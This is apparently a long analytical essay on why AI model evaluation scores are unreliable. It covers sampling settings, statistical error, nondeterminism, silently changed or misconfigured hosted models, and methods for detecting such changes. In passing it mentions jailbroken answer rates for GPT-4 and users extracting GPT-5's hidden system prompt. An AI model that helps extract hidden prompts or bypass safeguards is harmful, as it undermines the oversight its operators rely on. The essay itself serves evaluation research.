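Whatever the cause, comparing these models at the same temperature can favour either of them. At 1.0, E led F on Intercode by 67.5% to 56.5%. If E also scored about 67.5% at 0.55, a 39% fall would take it to roughly 41% at 1.15, well below F. An evaluator who ran both models at 1.15 to treat them equally would then have reversed the ranking.

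The institutes recommend trying several settings on a handful of tasks and then using the best one for each model. A test that small can detect only large effects. With ten tasks and ten attempts at each, a success rate near 50% has a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of about five percentage points, or more if results cluster by task. Even if temperature made no difference, the best of five temperature settings would score about six points above average by chance. Evaluators should therefore exclude the tasks used to choose the settings from the final score.

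Others can't check most of this because the models are anonymous. E and F are open models, and CAISI's implementation of Cybench is public, so an outside team could in principle repeat the experiment closely. Without the names, it can't run E with a top_k of 64, settle the labelling contradiction with new data or see what settings the developers recommend. It also can't tell how well the findings apply to current frontier models. E solved only about 10% of its Cybench attempts, while Kimi K2 Thinking scored 40% in CAISI's tests in late 2025.

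### Budgets, prompts and broken tasks

Doubling the token limit barely helped, even though E reached the limit on 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, compared with 19% for F. E produced nearly identical consecutive reasoning steps in 55% of its runs, whereas F often gave up early. The institutes also used the logs to estimate results under lower limits, counting a success only if the agent had reached it within the smaller budget. By this estimate, both models stopped improving before 1 million tokens. F's success rate rose faster on Intercode and passed 50% at 125,000 tokens, so F would probably have compared better with E under a tight budget than under a generous one. Seah and colleagues acknowledge that stronger models may make better use of the extra tokens.

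The two prompts that asked for more reasoning didn't help either. These are the average success rates on Intercode, in per cent:

| Prompt | Model E | Model F | E's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 67.5 | 56.5 | 11.0 |
| Chain-of-thought instructions | 62.0 | 55.6 | 6.4 |
| Step-by-step instructions with an example | 62.8 | 50.8 | 12.0 |

HiBayES found no significant effect of the prompt, but its statistical model assumes that a prompt affects E and F equally, so it could miss a prompt that lowers the score of only one of them. This version fitted better than the other combinations of effects the institutes tried, so any such difference is probably modest.

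The prompt had a bigger effect in CAISI's evaluation of GLM-5.2. CAISI ran the mathematics benchmarks with a prompt from Z.ai that asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score, and scores were 5–10% lower without it. The five models in CAISI's table are within four points of one another on each of those benchmarks, so the prompt could matter more than the choice of model. CAISI does not make clear whether every model got the prompt. It cites Z.ai's page for GLM-5.2, a model released in June. CAISI seems to have reused its May scores for GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, so those two presumably ran without the prompt.

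Removing the Python tool had less effect than the institutes expected, because the agents ran Python from the command line instead. But E then used 13 times as many tokens on Intercode, and F's use rose by an even larger factor. With a tight token limit, losing the tool might have lowered the scores considerably. The institutes changed one setting at a time, so they could not detect such combined effects.

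Some of the tasks were faulty. One task's instructions referred to "encrypt.txt" when the file was called "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Another needed a file from the internet that an agent couldn't reach from the test machine, and each model failed it in all ten attempts. A keyword search found signs of environment problems in 40% of F's failures and 13% of E's. Keyword searches produce false alarms, and some of those failures would have happened anyway. Still, the faults may have lowered F's score more than E's, which would have distorted the comparison as well as the individual scores.

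None of these tests varied reasoning effort, although it is often easier to control than temperature on frontier models. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note that reasoning models don't let users set a temperature, so they ran those models on the vendors' defaults. An evaluator comparing such a model with a downloaded one can't set the same temperature for both, even if that seems fair.

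### What changes when nothing changes

Repeated attempts at the same task often had different outcomes, even with every setting fixed. In ten attempts at each of the 79 Intercode tasks, F both succeeded and failed on 45 tasks (57%), and E did on 39 (49%).

An overall score varies less than this suggests, because gains on some tasks offset losses on others. On Intercode, the standard deviation between attempts was still 4.5 points for E and 5.5 for F. With a standard deviation of five points, two single-attempt runs of the same model will differ by more than ten points about one time in six.

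Averaging over several attempts reduces this noise, but with diminishing returns. In the joint exercise, uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off. That is what one would expect from the formula for the standard error (SE) when n questions each get K attempts:

**SE² = (B + W/K) / n**

B is the variance between questions, which is high when some questions are easy for the model and others are hard. W is the average variance within a question, which is high when the model often answers the same question correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on the next. More attempts per question reduce only the W term.

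Suppose an evaluation has 79 tasks and an average success rate of 60%, with the variance between tasks (B) and the variance between attempts at the same task (W) both equal to 0.12. The standard error is 5.5 percentage points with one attempt per task, 4.3 with five and 4.1 with ten. More attempts at the same tasks could not bring it below 3.9. Attempting 158 tasks once each would also give 3.9, with far fewer attempts.

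### Why temperature zero does not guarantee the same answer

The same prompt often produces different answers across runs even at a temperature of zero, where the software always picks the most likely token. This happens mainly because of rounding.

Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1230, 4 and 4. From left to right, 1230 + 4 = 1234, which rounds to 1230, and adding the second 4 gives 1230 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1230 + 8 = 1238, which rounds to 1240.

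A language model computes enormous numbers of such sums, and the order of addition depends on how busy the server is. To save time, the server processes requests from several users together in a batch. The programs that do the arithmetic divide up the sums differently for different batch sizes, so other people's requests can slightly change the numbers used to compute an evaluator's answer. *LLM-42*, a 2026 paper on this problem, describes how these small differences spread through the model's layers and from one token to the next. When the two most likely tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which one is chosen, and the model then continues from a different text.

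Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, tests this explanation. The lab gave an open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens, but 992 then gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". After the lab switched to programs that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

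Repeated runs can produce numerical differences because the user's request may be processed in a different batch each time. Many people instead blame the random order in which a graphics chip's parallel calculations may finish, but Thinking Machines Lab found that the same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on the same chip, gave exactly the same result each time. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that fixing the random seed doesn't solve the problem, because a seed controls the random draw of tokens but not these numerical differences.

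The fix slows the model down. In the lab's speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with the improved fixed-order version. According to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), serving frameworks have begun to adopt such programs. The programs are useful mainly to evaluators who host a model themselves, since an API customer can't install them on the vendor's servers. They also don't guarantee the same answer on another chip or software version. In experiments cited in the same paper, the number and type of chips, the numerical precision and the batch size changed the accuracy of reasoning models even though the software always chose the most likely token.

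Many of the changes are harmless, as when a model gives the same answer in other words. But *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) points to evidence that the final answers a grader extracts from the text also vary. Batching may not be the only cause. In *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson (2026) ran a small Llama model locally, one request at a time with fixed seeds, and still got an average of about nine distinct answers per 100 runs. The study is small and gives few details about the cause, so it is weak evidence, but batching can't explain the result if the setup was as described.

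Agent runs have more chances to diverge because one changed token can lead to a different command and then a different response from the environment. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models as agents on two benchmarks, with five attempts at each task and the temperature at zero where they could set it. They scored consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeeded, and averaged the scores over tasks. A task with five successes or five failures scores 1, one with four successes scores 0.36, and one with three scores 0.04. Consistency was low for all the models, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones.

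This study can't show how much of the inconsistency is numerical. The reasoning models ran on default settings, so random sampling may have contributed. One benchmark also involves browsing the web, where pages can change between attempts. Evaluators still care most about the total variation, which shows that they need repeated runs even with the temperature set to zero. Zero may also be a poor setting for measuring capability if a model performs better at a higher temperature.

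### What an error bar covers

The right error bar for a score depends on what the score is meant to measure. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in the test, from generalised accuracy, which is performance on all questions of a similar kind.

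The questions are fixed when measuring benchmark accuracy, so B drops out of the formula above and the evaluator can make the error as small as they like by running enough attempts. B remains for generalised accuracy because another set of questions might have been easier or harder. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. A government that wants to know which model is better at chemistry usually needs to compare generalised accuracy.

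NIST's proposed method is a generalised linear mixed model. A simple version uses essentially the same formula as CAISI's capability ratings, with the added assumption that the questions' difficulties are random draws from a bell curve. It is called "mixed" because it combines fixed abilities with random question effects. Pooling the answers of many models gives more information about each question and can narrow the error bars. The error bars can be misleading if the assumptions are wrong, for example if a question is easy for one family of models and hard for another.

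Keller and colleagues tried the method on GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (a set of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in several languages). A group of their 22 models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, reading simple tables and spotting invalid arguments. The variance breakdown shows that the models answered each question more consistently on the table task than on the argument task, but their scores varied more from question to question. Extra questions would therefore improve precision more on the table task, while extra attempts would improve it more on the argument task.

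CAISI's GLM-5.2 report gives simple standard errors for benchmark scores, but the error bars on its capability ratings are 95% intervals, which are about twice as wide. A reader who mistakes the "± 2.0" after a score for a 95% interval will think the result is about twice as precise as it is.

Readers can use these margins to estimate how many answers CAISI collected. If answers are independent and each is marked right or wrong, their number is roughly p(1 − p)/SE², where p is the score and SE is the margin. On SWE-Bench Verified, which has 489 tasks, GPT-5.5's 81.0 ± 1.8 fits one attempt at nearly every task, but DeepSeek V4 Pro's 73.6 ± 2.8 fits only about 250 answers. On SMT 2025, Mythos Preview's 95.0 ± 3.5 fits about 40 answers, while the other models' margins fit roughly 230. CAISI doesn't mention either difference in its notes to the table. If the models attempted different subsets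 of the tasks, differences in difficulty could account for part of the gaps in their scores.

The error margins on OTIS-AIME are probably too narrow for estimating accuracy on similar questions. They are calculated as if all 210 answers (seven per question) were independent, but repeated attempts at one question aren't independent evidence about mathematics in general. GLM-5.2's score of 98.6% means it got three of the 210 answers wrong. If all three were on the same question, the standard error for accuracy on similar questions would be 1.4 points instead of the reported 0.8.

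### Testing two gaps in CAISI's table

To test whether a gap between two models' scores could be due to chance, an evaluator divides the gap by its standard error to get z. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the standard error of the gap is √(SE₁² + SE₂²), where SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the two scores. By convention, the gap is statistically significant if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, which would happen 5% of the time if the two models were equally good.

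| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Gap | SE of gap | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 91.4 ± 2.0 | 95.5 ± 1.5 | 4.1 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| PortBench | 41.7 ± 4.5 | 78.0 ± 2.6 | 36.3 | 5.2 | 7.0 |

On GPQA-Diamond, the 95% interval for GPT-5.5's lead runs from about −1 to 9 points, so these figures don't establish a clear difference. A reader who mistook the margins for 95% intervals would see ranges that don't overlap and conclude that GPT-5.5 was better. On PortBench, the interval runs from about 26 to 46 points. Chance is not a plausible explanation for a gap that large, but a faulty setup could still explain it.

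The GPQA-Diamond result might become clear if CAISI released each model's answers to individual questions. Assuming 200 questions with one attempt each, GLM-5.2 got about 17 wrong and GPT-5.5 about nine, but the scores in the table don't show how many questions both models missed. If GLM-5.2 also missed all nine of the questions that GPT-5.5 missed, then only one model was right on eight questions, and it was GPT-5.5 each time. Equally good models would produce such a one-sided result only once in 128 tests. If the models missed entirely different questions, GPT-5.5 alone was right on 17 and GLM-5.2 alone on nine, a difference that could easily be luck.

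A reader who scans the whole table for significant gaps can make about 80 comparisons between pairs of models on individual benchmarks. If no two models truly differed, about four of the 80 would still pass the 5% test by chance. A gap with a z of 7 would survive any reasonable correction for this, but one with a z of 2 would not.

Rankings can be even less certain than gaps. Sarkar (*How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, 2026) ranked eight open models by how consistently they extracted the structure of a prompt. He then repeatedly drew random sets from the original prompts and ranked the models again on each set. The last-placed model kept its position 99% of the time, but the leader kept its position only 68% of the time and the middle four only 27–48%. The study was very small, with at most 22 prompts per model, and a larger one would give a firmer ranking. Researchers could easily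 apply the same check to a government's table if the individual results were public.

### How many answers a re-test needs

Suppose a model scored 80% in March and an evaluator wants to know whether its accuracy has since dropped to 77%. If each run uses a fresh sample of questions, the number of independent answers needed per run is approximately

**N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²**

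The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%. The 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size (80% power). With p₁ = 0.80 and p₂ = 0.77, the calculation is 7.84 × 0.3371 / 0.0009, or roughly 2,900 answers in each run.

Most benchmarks in these comparisons are far smaller. With one answer per question and the same 80% power, the smallest detectable drop from a score of 80% is about eight points with 489 questions, about 12 with 200, and about 33 with 30.

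Using the same questions in both runs makes the test more sensitive because differences in question difficulty cancel out. If half of the variance in answers lies between questions, the evaluator needs about 1,500 answers per run instead of 2,900. Repeated attempts at the same question count as much as answers to new questions here, because the evaluator is testing whether the model's performance on this benchmark has changed. Seven or eight attempts at each of 200 questions would therefore be enough. A single attempt at each would detect the three-point fall less than one time in five.

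## Models that change behind an unchanged name

When a re-test shows a real drop in a model's score, the evaluator still has to work out what changed. Both tests used the same model name, but the vendor may since have pointed that name to a newer version, altered the weights or changed the serving configuration. A fault in the vendor's systems can also lower the score. Requesting a dated snapshot protects against only some of these problems.

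| What changed | Example | Does a dated snapshot rule it out? |
|---|---|---|
| The version behind an alias | "deepseek-chat" comes to mean a newer DeepSeek model | Yes |
| The weights | The vendor trains the model further and keeps the name | Only if the vendor keeps its word |
| The serving configuration | The vendor lowers the precision or caps the output | No |
| Nothing intended (a fault) | A bug sends some requests to the wrong servers | No |

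Aliases are the easiest problem to avoid. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (Ballı, 2026) checked two of them during a study in July 2026. "deepseek-chat" pointed to DeepSeek-V4-Flash and "gemini-flash-latest" to gemini-3.5-flash, and neither changed during the study. But DeepSeek released V4-Flash in April and Google made Gemini 3.5 Flash generally available in May, so anyone using those aliases in March was presumably testing older models.

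When a provider names a snapshot, it promises that the weights will stay the same. Outsiders can't inspect a closed model's weights to check, and the promise doesn't normally cover the hardware, the precision or the software. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) gives three reasons why such studies are hard to reproduce, one of which is that commercial models "evolve beyond version identifiers".

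### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

The best-known study of changing models compared two snapshots that were both still available. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, gave the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 the same tasks at a temperature of 0.1. The versions had separate names, so the study doesn't show OpenAI altering a model behind a fixed one. It shows how far results could move for someone whose alias switched from March to June. These are GPT-4's results, in per cent:

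| Task | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Telling prime numbers from composite ones | 84.0 | 51.1 |
| Writing code that runs exactly as delivered | 52 | 10 |
| The same code with any extra text removed | 52 | 70 |
| Answering questions as a Wikipedia-searching agent | 1.2 | 37.8 |
| US medical licensing questions | 86.6 | 82.4 |
| Share of opinion-poll questions answered | 97.6 | 22.1 |
| Share of sensitive questions answered after a jailbreak | 78 | 31 |

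Many people took the paper as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that the paper showed a change in behaviour, not a loss of ability. They argued that a model gets its capabilities from pre-training, which costs too much to repeat, while vendors regularly fine-tune their models, which changes how they respond.

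The critics were clearly right about the code. The June version of the model put formatting marks around its programs, and the automatic grader rejected them. The first version of the paper counted only whether the code ran as delivered. The current version also reports results with the extra text removed, which show an 18-point gain instead of a 42-point fall. The test had only 50 problems, so chance could just barely explain even that gain.

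Chen and colleagues at first tested the models only on prime numbers, so a model that always answered "prime" would have got full marks. Narayanan and Kapoor added 500 composite numbers and concluded that all the models were guessing. The March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime", while the June version almost always guessed "composite".

Chen and colleagues now use 500 primes and 500 composites. The June version called about 99% of these numbers composite, so its 51% accuracy is no better than chance. A simple shortcut would match the March version's 84%. The composites are a random sample from 1,000 to 20,000, and about two-thirds of the composites in that range are divisible by 2 or 5. A model that called a number composite if its last digit was even or 5, and prime otherwise, would get all 500 primes and about 337 composites right, which is 84%. This doesn't prove that GPT-4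 used the shortcut, but the March version did badly on Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier test, which left out such easy composites.

Changed behaviour still matters to an evaluator who runs the same program twice. The March version scored 1.2% as an agent at least partly because its replies didn't follow the format the agent software expected. In one example it had found the right answer, but the software returned an error. The June version followed the format better and scored almost 37 points higher. So formatting lowered one of the June scores and raised another, and neither change is strong evidence about the model's knowledge.

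To control for randomness, the study also compared two runs of the same version. GPT-3.5 changed 27% of its answers to the opinion questions between March and June, but two runs of the same version differed on only 2.8% (March) or 7.0% (June). An average score can hide such changes. GPT-4's medical score fell by about four points, while 12% of its answers changed.

### Three faults at Anthropic

The best-documented changes within named versions are accidents. In August and September 2025, three bugs made Claude's answers worse for some users some of the time. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* gives the details:

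| Fault | Models | Dates | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to servers set up for very long inputs | Sonnet 4 | 5 August to 4 September, later on some platforms | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Unlikely tokens got high probabilities, such as Thai characters in English answers | Opus 4 and 4.1; Sonnet 4 | 25–28 August; 25 August to 2 September | Not stated |
| A compiler bug could drop the most likely token | Haiku 3.5, probably Opus 3, possibly Sonnet 4 | Late August to 4 September (Haiku 3.5) or 12 September (Opus 3) | Not stated |

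Anthropic had earlier said that the problem with Opus 4 and 4.1 lasted 56.5 hours (Willison, 2025, *Anthropic status*). That duration fits the dates in the table.

The compiler bug shows how a change meant to improve a model can harm it. Anthropic's models compute token probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but the compiler for Google's TPU chips converted some operations to 32 bits. Different parts of the program could then identify different tokens as the most likely, and the most likely token sometimes disappeared from the choices. Anthropic noticed this in December 2024, when it occasionally happened at temperature zero, and added a workaround. In August 2025 it rewrote the sampling code and removed the workaround. That exposed a second bug, this one in a fast method for finding the most likely tokens. The method gave completely wrong results for certain batch sizes, so the same prompt could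 work on one request and fail on the next.

Users noticed the problem before Anthropic did and began complaining in early August. Anthropic could not distinguish these complaints from normal feedback and opened an investigation only late in the month. Its evaluations had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. On 29 August, a routine load-balancing change sent many more requests to the wrong servers. Complaints jumped that day, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them to the change.

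A government test during those weeks might also have missed the problem. At a rate of 0.8%, the routing fault would have affected about four questions in a 489-question benchmark. Agent runs were more likely to be affected because they involve many requests. If each request had independently carried a 0.8% risk, 55% of 100-request runs would have included at least one misrouted request. However, routing was "sticky", meaning that follow-up requests tended to go to the same wrong server. The fault would therefore have affected fewer runs, but it would have affected those runs throughout.

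The effects also varied by platform. At the peak, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted on Anthropic's service, but never more than 0.18% on Amazon's and almost none on Google's. The fault that produced stray characters didn't affect Amazon's or Google's services. An evaluator who recorded the platform and time of each request could use Anthropic's account to find and repeat the suspect runs. CAISI's first DeepSeek evaluation, published that September, included Opus 4. NIST's summary gives no dates for the runs, so readers can't tell whether any took place between 25 and 28 August.

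Anthropic says it doesn't typically share this much technical detail about its infrastructure. Similar faults at other vendors may have left no public trace.

### The same weights on different hosts

Many companies sell access to the same open-weight models, so testers can compare hosts to see how much factors other than the weights affect scores. In August 2025 the testing company Artificial Analysis ran OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on the AIME 2025 mathematics contest 32 times at each of several hosts. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) reports the median scores. Six hosts reached 93.3%, Amazon got 83.3%, Microsoft's Azure 80.0% and CompactifAI 36.7%.

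CompactifAI sells heavily compressed models, so it was arguably serving a different model. Azure's problem was an old version of vLLM, a widely used inference program. That version ignored the requested reasoning effort, so requests for "high" ran at "medium". Microsoft fixed this, and by 20 August Azure had also reached 93.3%. Someone who tested the model on Azure before and after the fix would have seen its score rise 13 points with the same weights and the same request.

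A year later Artificial Analysis (2026) turned these checks into an index that combines tool calls, hard exam questions and recall from long documents. The company runs the official weights on its own servers and expresses each host's accuracy as a percentage of that reference score. Its *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* shows that 15 hosts of that model ranged from 78% (Google Vertex) to 104% (Amazon Bedrock) in late 2026. The 11 hosts in its *Kimi K3 (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* ranged only from 95% to 101%.

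People often blame quantisation for such gaps, and hosts do differ in precision: Artificial Analysis lists both 4-bit and 8-bit versions of GLM-5.2. But the causes that Artificial Analysis reports for the largest gaps are more mundane:

- Some hosts of GLM-5.2 cap the length of the output, which cuts the model off before it has finished reasoning. The strictest hosts scored half the reference or less on the exam questions.
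- Hosts of gpt-oss-120b read and format tool calls differently. Some scored 22% on the tool-calling test, compared with 37% for the reference.
- Some hosts of gpt-oss-120b produce far fewer reasoning tokens at the same requested effort, or accept less text than the long documents contain.

Most hosts of DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the reference, and DeepSeek's own service scored slightly above it. CAISI also ran V4 Pro on its own servers. These results are somewhat reassuring because they show that a careful private installation can come close to the developer's, but they don't show that CAISI's did.

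Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* counts a host as matching the reference if the 95% confidence interval for its score includes 100%. The tool-calling test has only three repeats, so its intervals are wide, and a host with erratic results can pass more easily than a steady one with the same average. Bedrock's score of 104% may be due to chance, or the reference installation may not be achieving the model's full performance.

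A host's price does not indicate how its service differs from the developer's. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that most hosts charge within 5% of the developer's price, although context windows and speed vary widely.

Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* compares other companies' copies of its Kimi models with Moonshot's own service by sending 4,000 requests to each host. It measures how often the host's model decides to call a tool when the official one does, and what share of those calls have a valid format. In November 2025, the valid share for Kimi K2 0905 was 100% at several hosts and 72% at the lowest. On the decision to call a tool, Moonshot's service scored only about 84% when compared with its own earlier answers, so the company accepts any score above 80%. Groq scored 70% and Nebius 51%.

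Moonshot sells the service it uses as the standard, so it has an interest in the result. Still, half of its test set is public, and an outside engineer has traced the causes of one failure in detail. In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, the engineer ran the downloaded weights and got 218 valid tool calls, against 1,286 from Moonshot's service. The software had dropped a setting that marks the start of the model's turn, converted empty messages into stray text in the prompt, and discarded calls with slightly wrong identifiers. After repairs to the prompt template, the number of valid calls rose to 1,007.

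Another 318 calls still failed, some of them because the model called tools that the request hadn't offered. Moonshot's own service prevents this with a component called the "Enforcer", and it also corrects malformed identifiers before they reach the model. This software isn't included with the downloadable weights, so an evaluator who installs the weights correctly can still get a lower score than one who tests Moonshot's service.

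Evaluators cause some of the discrepancies. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* reports that wrong sampling settings explained a significant portion of the odd benchmark scores users had reported for K2 Thinking. Moonshot's API now requires a temperature of 1.0 and a top_p of 0.95 in thinking mode, so nobody can test the model there at temperature zero. The company's newer set of checks includes AIME 2025, because long answers reveal quantisation damage and memory bugs that short benchmarks miss. The full set took about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each.

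### How an outsider can detect a change

Re-running a benchmark is an expensive way to find out whether a model has changed, since a three-point fall can take more than a thousand answers to see. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare the text itself, which contains far more information than a mark of right or wrong. Their test works as follows:

1. Choose about 25 prompts. Theirs were short passages from Wikipedia in five languages for the model to continue.
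2. Collect about ten answers per prompt from a trusted reference, such as downloaded weights, and as many from the API, with the same sampling settings. Each answer is at most 50 tokens long.
3. Compare the answers to each prompt in pairs, counting the positions at which both have the same token.
4. Calculate how much more the answers resemble others from their own source than answers from the other source.
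5. Shuffle the labels "reference" and "API" many times and recalculate. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a result as large as the real one, conclude that the two sources differ.

The quantity in the fourth step is

**D = (average match within the reference) + (average match within the API) − 2 × (average match between them)**

If answers from the same source agree at 12 positions on average and answers from different sources agree at 11, D is 12 + 12 − (2 × 11) = 2. If both sources are the same model, D should be close to zero.

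With ten answers per prompt, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% across the quantised and watermarked models. It was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones, a difference that probably matters little in practice. It also detected light fine-tuning more than half the time. Each audit of a commercial API cost less than a dollar. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 services offering Meta's Llama models and flagged 11. One or two false alarms would be normal among 31 faithful services, so most of the 11 flags were probably correct. Some of the flagged services were further from Meta's weights than an entirely different model would have been.

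The test doesn't show whether a change made the model better or worse, or whether it would affect a chemistry score. With 50-token answers, it also can't detect a cap on long outputs or a broken tool parser, which caused some of the largest gaps between hosts. Evaluators can use their own prompts and longer answers, but this costs more.

Intermittent changes are even harder to detect. If only a fraction ε of requests go to a different model, D shrinks to ε² of its full value. In the worst hour of Anthropic's routing fault, 16% of requests were affected, which would reduce D to 2.6% of its full value. At 0.8%, D would fall to less than 0.01%. A test of this size would almost certainly have missed the fault for most of August. A dishonest vendor could use the same effect to avoid detection by sending only one request in ten to a cheaper model.

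Evaluators can't download a closed model's weights to use as a reference, so they have to save answers from the API on the day of the original test and compare new ones with them. This comparison can reveal a later change, but not whether the API was serving the right model during the original test.

*DiFR* (2025) describes another method, the Rank-based Uniformity Test by Zhu and colleagues, which needs only one answer per prompt from the API. The evaluator also generates about 100 answers to the prompt on a local copy of the model, scores each answer by how highly the local copy ranks its tokens, and finds where the API's answer falls among the local ones. If the models are the same, every position from first to last is equally likely. Too many API answers near one end suggest a different model. Sending a prompt once looks more like ordinary traffic than sending it ten times, so a vendor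 would find it harder to recognise the audit and respond with the genuine model. But the evaluator needs the model's weights, so the method can't be used on closed models.

Some APIs also return the probabilities that the model gave to its tokens, usually as logarithms, which can reveal very small changes in the model. Suppose an update lowers the probability of a particular first word from 60% to 55%. An evaluator who can see only the words needs about 1,500 answers before the change and 1,500 after it to have an 80% chance of noticing. With the probabilities, the evaluator needs one request before and one after, plus a few repeats to measure the rounding noise from batching. This costs almost nothing, but a vendor can stop returning the probabilities or return false ones.

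The easiest check is to record a fingerprint supplied by the vendor. OpenAI introduced one in 2023, a short code in each response that should change when the company changes the system behind the model. A changed fingerprint is a good reason to repeat a test, but an unchanged one is weaker evidence that the system is the same, because the vendor decides what counts as a change. For example, a fingerprint tied to the software version would presumably have changed when Anthropic rewrote its sampling code, but perhaps not when it adjusted how servers shared the load.

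| Method | What the evaluator needs | Cost | How a vendor could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing two sets of answers | Reference weights or saved answers | Under $1 per audit | Recognise the repeated prompts, or swap models on a small share of requests |
| Rank test | Reference weights | One API answer and about 100 local ones per prompt | Swap models on a small share of requests |
| Token probabilities | An API that returns them, and saved values | A few requests | Withhold or falsify the numbers |
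| Vendor's fingerprint | An API that returns it | None | Leave the code unchanged |

All of these methods work better against carelessness than against deception. Carelessness is probably the more common problem in government comparisons, since the documented cases are mostly bugs, old software and output limits. *DiFR* also discusses checks in which the vendor and the verifier share the random seed. These remove most of the sampling randomness, so the verifier can check nearly every token against a local copy, but they need the vendor's cooperation as well as the weights.

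### When the vendor retires the model

Once a company retires a closed model, nobody outside the company can run it. In 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor complained that OpenAI kept its snapshots for only a few months and regularly made developers move to newer ones. A vendor's notice period is in effect how long other teams have to repeat a published test, and if an evaluation is published months after its runs, much of that time may already have passed.

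When the original model is no longer available, another team can still re-mark its saved answers, look for faulty tasks or recalculate the error bars. But it can't test whether the setup caused a gap in scores, because that would require running the model again with a different prompt, a larger token budget or a second set of questions. Even if the vendor has kept the weights and agrees to run them, it would also have to restore the inference software, filters and system prompt used at the time, since a change in any of these could change the score.

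Models with open weights are easier to retest later. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and by the autumn Artificial Analysis listed it as deprecated because a newer Kimi model had come out. Hosts may drop K3, but anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can still run it. Artificial Analysis ran its copy on eight Nvidia B300 chips and published the software version and settings.

The American side of government comparisons between Chinese and American models will therefore become harder to check. In ten years a sceptic could still download DeepSeek V4 Pro and repeat CAISI's public benchmarks on it, but could test GPT-5.5 only if OpenAI still offered it or had released the weights. Estimates of how many months one country trails the other also rely on older American models as milestones. CAISI estimated V4 Pro's lag by matching it to GPT-5. If OpenAI retires GPT-5 before CAISI builds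 its next benchmark, CAISI can't run GPT-5 on the new tasks and will have to rely on its results from the old ones.

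## System prompts and safeguards that outsiders cannot see

Even if a vendor never changes a model's weights, it can add instructions to an evaluator's prompt, route the prompt to a different model, or filter the model's inputs and outputs. Vendors document much of this, but outsiders found some of it only by probing the models.

### Instructions the vendor adds

*GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt* (Willison, 2025) uses two short requests to show that OpenAI adds text to GPT-5 API calls. Willison asked for the current date and got the right one, which a model can't know from its training. Willison then added a system prompt telling GPT-5 to speak French, and it gave the date in French, so the added prompt had not replaced the hidden one.

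Another user, Tommy Hughes, extracted what seems to be a longer version of the hidden text, which sets a default verbosity of 3 on a scale of 1 to 10. Willison couldn't confirm the text but suspected it was accurate, and when asked for its setting, GPT-5 output about 3. Willison called for official documentation.

The date alone makes the model's input slightly different when it is re-tested on another day. This is usually harmless, but a default for short answers could matter more, for example if a grader gives marks for explanation. In *TO OPENAI*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer complained that GPT-5 wouldn't put code in code blocks without a special system prompt. This is only an anecdote, but an automatic grader that looks for code blocks would mark such answers wrong.

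OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* documents some changes to how its API assembles a prompt. Models from GPT-6.2 onwards receive the contents of the API's "instructions" field after the user's input, so an evaluator who runs the same program on GPT-5.5 and GPT-6.2 may give them the same words in a different order. The API also drops the model's earlier reasoning if a scaffold edits the conversation history, which OpenAI warns can make answers worse. A scaffold that trims old messages could therefore make GPT-6.2 perform worse without affecting a self-hosted rival. The guide also tells developers to leave temperature, top_p and token probabilities out of their requests, which rules out the cheapest method of detecting a changed model.

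Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its Claude apps and dates the changes. Willison quotes a passage, added to the Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 prompts on 19 November 2025, that allows Claude to insist on kindness from rude users. The passage probably wouldn't change a chemistry score, but adding it altered two existing products without changing their names.

### Whether to use the developer's preferred prompt

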